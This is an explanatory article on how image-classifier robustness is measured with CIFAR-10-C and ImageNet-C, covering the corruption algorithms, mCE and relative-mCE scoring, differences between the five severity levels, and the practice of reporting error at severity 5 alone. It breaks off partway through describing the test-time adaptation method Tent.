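# Corruption robustness benchmarks: CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C and what gains at the highest severity show

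## What corruption robustness means

Corruption robustness is the ability of an image classifier to keep giving the right label when the image is degraded, such as by noise, blur, fog or compression. Researchers usually measure it on two test sets, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) released with their paper *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Both consist of ordinary test images that a program has damaged in fifteen ways, each at five severities, from 1 (mildest) to 5 (strongest). Papers that propose a new training method typically report a lower error on one of these sets, sometimes only at severity 5. The significance of such a result depends on what "robust" means, and people have used the word in several senses.

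### Classifiers, datasets and shifts

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers train it on labelled images and then test it on images they held back. Its *clean error* is the share of undamaged test images it gets wrong. Most papers count only the classifier's best guess ("top-1"), but some accept the answer if the correct label is among its five best guesses ("top-5").

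CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten categories, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and over a million training images, which are much larger. The labels of its official test set are not public, so researchers normally test on its 50,000 validation images, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains. Hendrycks and Dietterich corrupted those validation images to make ImageNet-C.

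Clean error tends to understate the error a model will make on other data, because the test images come from the same source as the training images. A *distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on, and corrupting the images is one way to produce it. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the error of the ImageNet classifiers of the time rose from 22% on the usual test images to 64% on ImageNet-C.

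The common remedy is *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of the training images. Random flips and crops have long been routine. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) explain in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that augmentation looks promising here because both corruptions and typical augmentations change a picture's colours, textures or geometry but not its content.

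A corruption must, by definition, leave an image's correct label unchanged, however much it alters the pixel values. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) classes such changes as "safe" for this reason. This is partly an assumption about what people can recognize. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as running "from negligible to pulverizing", and a person may not be able to name the object at the pulverizing end.

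### The average case and the worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over a set of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the image-label pairs come from; in practice, the test set. $C$ is the set of corruptions, $c$ is one of them, and $c(x)$ is the image after that corruption. $\mathbb{P}$ is the probability that the classifier labels the corrupted image correctly, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over corruptions. So one picks a corruption, applies it to every test image, notes the accuracy, does the same for the other corruptions and takes the mean. (The original paper prints one bracket in the wrong place. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits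 of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) gives the formula as above.)

The formal definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption in the set $C$ by how often it occurs in the real world. The benchmark instead uses fifteen hand-picked corruptions and weights them equally, so fog counts as much as JPEG compression. A motorway camera and a photo-sharing site would each need different weights.

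Much of the earlier work on robustness dealt with *adversarial examples*: images that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, in order to fool a particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the adversarial measure as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \; \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the change added to the pixel values, $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of that change under one of several standard measures of length (the choice of $p$ fixes which), and $b$ is a small limit on it. The minimum over $\delta$ takes the place of the average over $c$. Corruption robustness is accuracy under typical damage, and adversarial robustness is accuracy under the most harmful change within the limit.

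Anyone who compares papers should know that this is not quite the usual adversarial formula. With the minimum outside the probability, a single $\delta$ has to serve for every image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead take the worst case separately for each image, inside the average. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, describe the matching accuracy measure, which one can write as

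$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y \;\text{ for every allowed } \delta\big)$$

The test is harsher if the attacker can choose a different change for each image than if the same change must be used on all of them. Suppose there are two test images and two allowed changes, and each change makes the classifier mislabel a different image. Accuracy is 50% if the attacker must use the same change on both images, but zero if the attacker can choose one for each.

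The two kinds of robustness also differ in how hard they are to measure. Computing worst-case accuracy exactly is intractable in general, as Croce and colleagues note, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and obtain an upper bound, which a better attack may later lower. Corruption accuracy is an average over a fixed set of images, so it is quick to compute and repeatable, but the average can hide a complete failure on one corruption. A classifier with 90% accuracy on fourteen corruptions and 0% on the fifteenth still scores 84%. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a compromise between average and worst case, in which a classifier must be robust to most perturbations rather than all.

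Robustness to adversarial examples does not guarantee robustness to corruptions. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary networks with networks trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. ResNet-50, a widely used network design, had an accuracy on ImageNet-C of 39.2% after ordinary training and 29.1% after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10-C, however, Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training helped slightly, lowering the average error over four network designs from 29.0% to 27.2%.

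### Why the test corruptions stay out of training

The code for the fifteen corruptions is public, so anybody could apply them to the training images. Mintun and colleagues point out that a model could then "trivially adapt" to the test. Its score would still show how well it handles those fifteen corruptions, but they are meant to represent everything else that can go wrong with an image, and the score would be poor evidence about the rest. Hendrycks and Dietterich likewise say that fitting the test corruptions directly would lead researchers to overestimate a model's robustness.

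The rule has softened slightly. The first version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), ruled out training on any of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. The 2019 version, which replaced it, discourages such training and says researchers should state clearly whether they did it. It permits training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and supplies four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation) for tuning a method before the final test.

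Which distortions count as "other distortions" is debatable. Uniform noise is not in the test set, but it is similar to Gaussian noise, which is. Rusak and colleagues put their own scores in brackets whenever a training corruption also occurred in the test. They also noticed that posterizing, which AugMix uses in training, produces images that look rather like JPEG damage. Mintun and colleagues argue more generally that leaving out the exact test corruptions may not be enough if the augmentations produce similar images. Excluding the test corruptions is still the convention. For example, *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) trains with random noise but omits every noise type found in its test sets.

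### What early experiments found about blur and noise

The worry about training on the test corruptions had experiments behind it, though they were less one-sided than later summaries suggest.

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, started from VGG-16, a network trained on mostly sharp ImageNet photographs. They trained it a little further on mixtures of sharp and blurred images and tested it on several types of blur. These are their top-5 accuracies:

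| Test images | Original network | Further training on sharp and defocused images | Further training on sharp and camera-shake images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Strong defocus blur | 61.0% | 87.0% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| Horizontal motion blur | 83.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich cite this work for the finding that training on one type of blur is not enough to cope with others. The table has one clear case, in which training on defocus blur made performance on horizontal motion blur slightly worse. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest this is because defocus removes fine detail equally in all directions, while linear motion removes it along only one. But training on camera shake helped a great deal with defocus, and training on defocus helped with camera shake. In their abstract, they describe "a fair amount of generalization"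 between types of blur.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet pictures sorted into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. A network trained on one distortion beat human observers on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, in which random pixels turn black or white, was close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, even though the two look much the same to a person. The group then trained networks on eight distortions, leaving out one type of noise. These networks reached high accuracy on the eight distortions and 11 to 14% on the missing noise. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored above 70%.

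Training on corrupted images can improve accuracy on corruptions the network has not seen. Hendrycks and colleagues take both papers to show that such a network will merely "memorize" the corruptions it has met and fail on new ones. This is a sound warning but too strong as a general rule, and the blur results are not the only evidence against it. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on clean images, adding Gaussian noise of a tuned strength to half of each batch. Accuracy on the twelve ImageNet-C corruptions that are not noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. They remark that Geirhos and colleagues had used vastly stronger noise. The two experiments also differ in other ways, such as whether the network was trained from scratch, so noise strength may not fully explain the different results.

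In the same experiment, average accuracy over all fifteen corruptions rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, but the gain was uneven. Three of the fifteen are types of noise, and these averages imply that accuracy on them rose from about 27% to about 59%. Noise, the part of the benchmark closest to the training data, therefore accounts for roughly three fifths of the overall improvement.

Networks have also changed since 2018. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes a later comparison of 52 networks with human observers on 17 sets of distorted or otherwise unfamiliar images. Networks trained on at least 14 million images were nearly as robust as the humans. The failures that Geirhos and colleagues found are best read as failures of networks trained on modest amounts of data and tested on heavily distorted images.

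### Three things a gain could mean

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that research which improves performance on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains", because the corruptions are "diverse and numerous". But they chose the fifteen corruptions deliberately rather than drawing a random sample from all those a camera or a website might produce, and some are closely related, such as the three kinds of noise and the four kinds of blur. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether gains on these fifteen carry over to corruptions in general.

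If a new method lowers a classifier's error on the benchmark, an honest test shows directly that the classifier has become better at these fifteen corruptions, but only on the dataset tested. The 2018 version of the paper warned that results on 32-by-32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones, which would apply to going from CIFAR-10-C to ImageNet-C. The 2019 version offers CIFAR-10-C without this warning. Adversarial training helped a little on the small images and hurt on the large ones, which suggests that the warning should have been kept.

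The classifier may also have become better at *corruptions of other kinds*, such as a photo filter that did not exist when the benchmark came out. In the formula, this means replacing $C$ with another set $C'$ while keeping the same underlying images. High accuracy on $C$ does not guarantee high accuracy on $C'$, as the salt-and-pepper experiment showed. Many researchers now check by testing on further sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports results on ImageNet-C, on ten newer corruptions that Mintun and colleagues chose to look unlike the original fifteen, and on twelve more based on 3D effects.

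A classifier may also have become better under *natural distribution shift*, on unaltered photographs that come from new places, cameras or periods, or that were collected in a different way. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift synthetic if somebody changed existing images to test robustness, and natural if the images are unmodified. One of their examples is ImageNetV2, for which other researchers repeated the collection of the ImageNet test set. In the formula, $c$ disappears and a new distribution $\mathcal{D}'$ replaces $\mathcal{D}$, so the quantity of interest is $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}'}(f(x)=y)$. Scene composition, lighting and the kinds of object shown may all differ at once, in ways that no one has written down as code. This is often the gain that matters most to people who deploy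 classifiers, but it is also the furthest from what ImageNet-C measures. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and often found little or no transfer from synthetic shifts to natural ones. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that adjust a model while it is in use, accordingly lists natural-shift datasets as a complement to the corruption benchmarks.

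## Building the corrupted test sets and computing the score

Each corruption is a short program, and Hendrycks and Dietterich sort the fifteen into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, coloured specks of the kind that bit errors cause.
- Blur: defocus blur; frosted glass blur; motion blur, from a fast-moving camera; and zoom blur, from a camera rushing towards an object.
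- Weather: snow; frost, meaning ice crystals on a lens or window; fog; and brightness, which varies with daylight.
- Digital: contrast; elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions; pixelation, from enlarging a low-resolution image; and JPEG compression.

The grouping is loose. Brightness counts as weather and contrast as digital, though both depend on lighting. CIFAR-10-C uses the same fifteen corruptions with different settings.

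### One algorithm from each group

The steps and settings below follow YAMLE, a machine-learning library whose corruption code is an adaptation of the released version.

For Gaussian noise, the program rescales every colour value $x$ from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, adds a random number and cuts off whatever falls outside the range:

$$x' = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; x + \varepsilon)\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

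Each pixel has three colour values, and each value gets its own random number. The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the severity.

Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels in a small disc around it, much as an out-of-focus lens spreads a point of light into a disc. The severity depends mainly on the disc's radius, and another setting softens the disc's edge.

Fog takes more work. The program draws a random cloud map $m$ with the diamond-square algorithm, which starts from a coarse grid and sets each new point to the average of its neighbours plus a random amount. It then halves the spacing, shrinks the random amount and repeats until every pixel has a value. After rescaling the map so that its largest value is 1, the program adds it to the image with strength $k$ and scales the total back down:

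$$x' = (x + k\,m)\cdot\frac{M}{M + k}$$

Here $M$ is the largest colour value in the image. If $M$ is 1 and $k$ is 3, the differences between the pixels of the original scene shrink to a quarter of their size. Another setting controls how rough the cloud looks.

The contrast corruption pulls every colour value towards the image's mean $\bar{x}$ for that colour:

$$x' = \bar{x} + k\,(x - \bar{x})$$

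With $k = 0.05$, an image whose pixel values span 0 to 255 is left with a range of about 13. The contrast corruption is deterministic, unlike noise and fog, which are randomly generated for each image.

These are the settings for severities 1 to 5:

| Setting | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 |
| Defocus blur, radius in pixels | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
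| Fog, strength $k$ | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 |
| Contrast, factor $k$ | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 |

Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues (2020), in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric*, give the same five noise values for ImageNet-C.

The same severity level can correspond to very different corruption strengths in the two datasets. At severity 5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 97 steps on the 0–255 scale in ImageNet-C and about 26 in CIFAR-10-C. Severity 3 noise in CIFAR-10-C is as strong as severity 1 noise in ImageNet-C, and the strongest CIFAR-10-C fog has the same $k$ as the weakest ImageNet-C fog. Defocus blur scales more closely with image size, with a severity 5 radius between 4% and 5% of the image's width in both datasets.

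### Whether severity 5 means the same for every corruption

Hendrycks and Dietterich give no rule for choosing these constants. They say only that corruptions occur at varying intensities, and the code just lists the numbers, which look hand-tuned. In some cases, the severity levels don't come from increasing a single parameter. For example, the elastic transformation for ImageNet-C bends the image in broad sweeps at severities 1 and 2 and in fine ripples from severity 3 on.

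Nobody adjusted the severity levels to make severity 5 equally hard for every corruption. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report accuracy at each level for contrast and fog. They used an Inception v3 for ImageNet-C and a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10-C, both with ordinary training.

| Severity | ImageNet-C contrast | ImageNet-C fog | CIFAR-10-C contrast | CIFAR-10-C fog |
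|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 61.3% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 56.5% | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 42.0% | 51.2% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 16.2% | 50.1% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 42.9% | 85.7% | 76.6% |

On ImageNet-C, contrast at severity 3 is about as hard as fog at severity 5, and at contrast severity 5 the network fails almost completely. On CIFAR-10-C, fog at severity 5 is harder than contrast at severity 5. Severity levels are therefore comparable mainly within one corruption on one dataset, which matters when a paper reports error only at severity 5.

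The same severity level can also affect accuracy differently for corruptions within a group. *SwordBench* (2026) describes tests of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, in which Gaussian noise visibly lowered accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise only from severity 4.

One way to put all corruptions on a common scale is to convert each corruption and severity level into an equivalent amount of Gaussian noise, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did. They used an image-quality measure to compute how far a corrupted image was from the original, then tried 40 noise strengths from 0.01 to 0.60 to find the one that gave the same distance. The answer depends on the measure. LPIPS, which is built on a classifier's internal features, was less sensitive to fog than two other measures were. Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that fog is visible at a glance even at severity 1, yet the objects behind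 it remain recognizable. A scale can match either how altered an image looks or how hard it is to classify, but not both. They also caution that the experiment is not conclusive.

### Corruptions that use scene depth

The defocus program uses the same disc everywhere in the picture, and the fog program places its clouds without regard to what is near and what is far. A real lens blurs an object more the further it lies from the plane of focus, and real fog hides a distant hill before it hides a nearby car. The standard optical model of fog makes this explicit:

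$$x' = x\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta d}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, $\beta$ is the density of the fog and $A$ is its colour. As $d$ increases from 0, the pixel goes from its original value towards $A$.

In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) built corruptions that account for the scene's geometry. They argue that such corruptions are more likely to occur in the real world. They also add "semantic" corruptions, such as one object blocking the view of another, which noise and blur cannot imitate. Their code is fast enough to corrupt images as they are needed, so they use it for data augmentation as well as testing.

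Applying the idea to a dataset like ImageNet requires estimating the depth of each pixel, because ordinary photographs do not record distance. Errors in that estimate become part of the test, and the resulting shift is still synthetic.

Still, tests with 3D effects can lead to different conclusions from ImageNet-C. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared twelve ways of estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels. Some methods that rely on the classifier's confidence did well on ImageNet-C but less well, for certain network designs, on a test set with 3D-aware shifts. (Other successors, such as ImageNet-C-bar and LAION-C, change the choice of corruptions and do not bring in depth.)

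### The files and the four extra corruptions

With 75 versions of every test image, ImageNet-C has 75 × 50,000 = 3,750,000 images, and CIFAR-10-C has 75 × 10,000 = 750,000.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so, as they point out, an image with Gaussian noise also has some JPEG damage. They stored CIFAR-10-C as uncompressed arrays of numbers. According to the official record, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), the first 10,000 images in each file are the test set at severity 1 and the last 10,000 are the test set at severity 5. A single label file applies to all the image files.

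There are also four extra corruptions, one for each group, meant for tuning a method before the final test. *Speckle noise* adds noise that tends to be larger in brighter pixels. *Gaussian blur* takes a weighted average in which distant pixels count for less. *Spatter* imitates rain or mud on the lens, and *saturate* makes colours stronger or weaker. Under the 2018 version of the paper, people could also train on the extra corruptions, but the 2019 version presents them as validation data.

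The four extra corruptions are not fully independent of the test corruptions. Speckle noise resembles the three test noises, and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur, so a method tuned on the extra four is partly tuned to the benchmark, although the rules allow it.

### From error rates to mCE

Write $E^{f}_{s,c}$ for the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The simplest summary is the average corruption error, the plain mean of all 75 error rates:

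$$\text{average corruption error} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to allow for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more than a change in brightness does. They therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. The *corruption error* (CE) for one corruption is

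$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of the fifteen CEs. Papers usually print both as percentages.

Computing the CE requires adding up each model's errors over the severities before dividing. For example, if there were only two severities, and a model had errors of 30% and 80% while AlexNet had 60% and 100%, the CE would be 110/160, or about 69%. Dividing at each severity and then averaging would incorrectly give 65%.

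The table shows the calculation for ResNet-50. The last column, the product of the other two, recovers ResNet-50's own error rate.

| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's average error, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 71% |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 82 | 73% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83 | 77% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75 | 62% |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89 | 74% |
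| Motion blur | 78.6% | 78 | 61% |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 80 | 64% |
| Snow | 86.7% | 78 | 68% |
| Frost | 82.7% | 75 | 62% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66 | 54% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71 | 61% |
| Elastic | 64.6% | 85 | 55% |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 77 | 55% |
| JPEG | 60.7% | 77 | 47% |

The fifteen CEs add up to 1,153, so their mean is 76.9. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7. The difference comes from rounding, because each printed CE, and therefore their mean, can be off by up to half a point.

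ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that, averaged over the corruptions, it makes about three quarters as many mistakes as AlexNet. The share of images it gets wrong is lower, about 61% on average, which agrees with the 39.2% accuracy that Rusak and colleagues measured. AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by definition and an average corruption error of about 79%. A network that does worse than AlexNet scores above 100, as the small network SqueezeNet does with 104.4.

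Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline would work, and that a baseline with 100% error would make mCE the plain average of the error rates. But the choice of baseline changes how much weight each corruption gets. Because AlexNet makes fewer mistakes on brightness than on impulse noise, an improvement of one percentage point on brightness lowers mCE 1.6 times as much as the same improvement on impulse noise.

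### Relative mCE

A network may score well on corrupted images merely because it is better at images in general. *Relative mCE* tries to isolate the damage that the corruptions do, by using the rise above clean error:

$$\text{Relative CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{f}_{s,c} - E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

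This formula subtracts the clean error at each of the five severities. The paper prints it without the inner brackets, so it could be read as subtracting the clean error only once, but the published numbers match the first reading. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% to about 70.9%, and AlexNet's from 43.5% to 88.6%. The ratio of the two rises is 47.0/45.1, or 104%, which is the figure in the paper. Subtracting the clean error once from the sum of the errors at the five severities would give 83%.

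Relative mCE is best read alongside clean error and mCE. A classifier that guessed at random among the 1,000 classes would be wrong 99.9% of the time on clean and corrupted images alike, so its relative mCE would be a perfect 0, while its mCE would be about 129. A single corruption can also shift the score substantially if it has little effect on AlexNet. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points, and SqueezeNet's relative CE on it is 229. That result accounts for nearly half the amount by which SqueezeNet's relative mCE, 117.9, exceeds 100.

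### What the 2019 results showed about architectures

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks that had trained only on clean ImageNet images:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
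| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by almost half and mCE by nearly a quarter, but relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed over those years, and that the lower mCE mostly reflected better overall accuracy.

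This conclusion depends on measuring damage as the difference between clean and corrupted accuracy. Corruption lowers AlexNet's accuracy by about 35 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 37, so the two are roughly equal on that measure. But AlexNet's clean accuracy was only 56.5%, while ResNet-50's was 76.1%. AlexNet therefore keeps 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 51%, which suggests that robustness had improved a good deal. Neither measure is obviously right, so a claim about "relative robustness" should be reported with the measure used.

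The finding also holds only up to ResNet. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%), yet has a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7) and a lower relative mCE (92.8 against 105.0). DenseNets pass features from earlier layers directly to many later ones, and Hendrycks and Dietterich credit this "feature aggregation" for the gain. The larger DenseNet and the larger ResNeXt also did better than their smaller versions on all three measures. Two networks that process an image at several scales at once had lower mCEs than ResNet-50 (73.3 and 73.6) despite a higher clean error (24.6%).

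### Saved files, image sizes and labels

The code is public, so testers can corrupt the validation images in memory instead of downloading the large set of saved files, but this can change the result drastically. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary Inception v3 with one trained with Gaussian noise as augmentation. On Gaussian noise computed in memory, the ordinary network scored 40.3% and the noise-trained one 67.5%. On the saved JPEGs, they scored 36.6% and 40.3%. At severity 5, the noise-trained network scored 57% in memory and 10% on the files, although a person can hardly see the difference between the images.

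Ford and colleagues attribute the gap to compression. JPEG changes the fine pattern of the noise, and the network had apparently learned to cope with one exact pattern. Image size may also have contributed. Inception networks normally take larger images than ResNets, and Hendrycks and Dietterich provide a separate edition of ImageNet-C for them. Running the standard files through an Inception network would mean enlarging the images and the noise in them. In either case, most of the apparent gain disappeared with a change unrelated to the object in the picture.

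The project's instructions, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces under *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, strongly recommend using the saved JPEGs so that every test is the same. Taori and colleagues treated in-memory and saved corruptions as separate test sets in their comparison of models.

The AlexNet errors in the denominator must come from the same kind of images as the errors in the numerator. The ordinary Inception v3 averaged 59.7% error on defocus blur with images corrupted in memory and 68.9% with the files. Dividing these by AlexNet's published 82.0% gives CEs of 73 and 84 for the same network.

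Cropping and resizing matter for the same reason. The official leaderboard uses 224-by-224-pixel images. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers a regenerated copy at that size, and its developers later corrected the order of cropping and resizing. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, note that papers have used slightly different pipelines. These differences affect comparisons. For example, the leaderboard lists an augmentation method called Patch Uniform at an mCE of 74.3, only 2.4 points better than the standard ResNet-50. But the ResNet-50 in the Patch Uniform paper had an mCE of 80.6, so the method gained 6.3 points over its own baseline.

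Rewritten code is another source of small differences. YAMLE's developers replaced the motion blur program. Their glass blur also moves all the pixels in one step, while the original moved them one after another, so the resulting images may differ.

On CIFAR-10-C, the most common confusion is over the name of the score. Many papers report a plain average of error rates and call it mCE, but Fischer and Alemi report CIFAR-10 mCEs of 61.2 and 52.0 that they computed relative to a baseline network from another paper. A reader who mistook 52.0 for an error rate would think the model very poor, since the ordinary Wide ResNet that Ford and colleagues tested was wrong only about 24% of the time. Fischer and Alemi also warn that their augmentation included brightness and contrast changes, which makes these two scores unsuitable for comparison with other papers.

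It helps to check which corruptions an average includes. The Python library `detectors` lists nineteen for CIFAR-10-C in alphabetical order, without separating the four validation corruptions, so looping over the whole list includes them in the average. Ford and colleagues average over fifteen corruptions on CIFAR-10-C, but they use speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of the standard Gaussian noise and frost. They also number the CIFAR severities from 0 to 4, so their "contrast-4" is severity 5.

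### What equal weights hide

Every corruption has the same weight, so the three kinds of noise make up a fifth of the score, however rare noise is in practice. A method that copes much better with noise can therefore improve the average even if it does worse on the other corruptions.

In CIFAR-10-C tests by Ford and colleagues, training with mild Gaussian noise raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 81.2% and accuracy on shot noise from 59.3% to 91.8%. But at severity 5, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 19.4% on contrast and from 76.6% to 38.0% on fog.

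If a paper reports results for each corruption, someone who knows roughly how often each one occurs can replace the equally weighted average with $\sum_c w_c E_c$, where $E_c$ is the error on corruption $c$ averaged over severities and the weights $w_c$ add up to 1. Suppose that a camera's bad images all suffer from either fog or shot noise. Averaged over severities, noise training raised the error on fog by 18.9 points and lowered the error on shot noise by 32.5. If these figures carried over to the camera, noise training would lower the weighted error as long as fog made up less than about 63% of the bad images.

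## Reporting error at the highest severity alone

A robustness score depends on the weight it gives to each severity as well as to each corruption. The original benchmark weights the five severities equally, and most research on training methods does the same. Hendrycks and colleagues averaged over all five for AugMix. *PixMix*, which introduced a later augmentation method, also reports this average, as does *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022). Other work counts only severity 5. Most of it concerns *test-time adaptation*, which means using the unlabelled test images to change a trained model during testing.

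Averaged over the five severities, ResNet-50 misclassifies about 61% of ImageNet-C images. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* reports an error of 82.0% at severity 5 alone, which falls to 62.5% with the adaptation method Tent. Tent therefore removes nearly a quarter of the errors at severity 5, but a reader who compared 62.5% with the 61% average would conclude that it had no benefit.

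### Where the convention comes from

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), is an early example. Its main results on CIFAR-10-C are for severity 5, and results for the milder levels are in an appendix. The method trains a network both to recognize objects and to predict how an image has been rotated. Object labels are not available during testing, but rotating the test image by program supplies the correct answer for the rotation task. A little more training on that task then adjusts the layers that the two tasks share.

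Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2021) then introduced Tent, which needs no second task and no special training beforehand. They reported error at the highest severity for CIFAR-10-C but averaged it over all severities for ImageNet-C.

Later researchers have mostly kept the first half of that practice. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites the Tent paper for "the established TTA protocol" and tests at severity 5 on both datasets. *MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also uses only severity 5. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than twenty adaptation methods and gives detailed ImageNet-C results only for severity 5.

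Reporting severity 5 alone is therefore well established for test-time adaptation, although the paper that people cite for the convention supports it only in part. For an ordinary training method, reporting severity 5 alone departs from normal practice, and readers have reason to ask why.

### How Tent adapts a model

Many networks contain normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a steady range. Such a layer takes a value $z$, subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ that the network learned in training:

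$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

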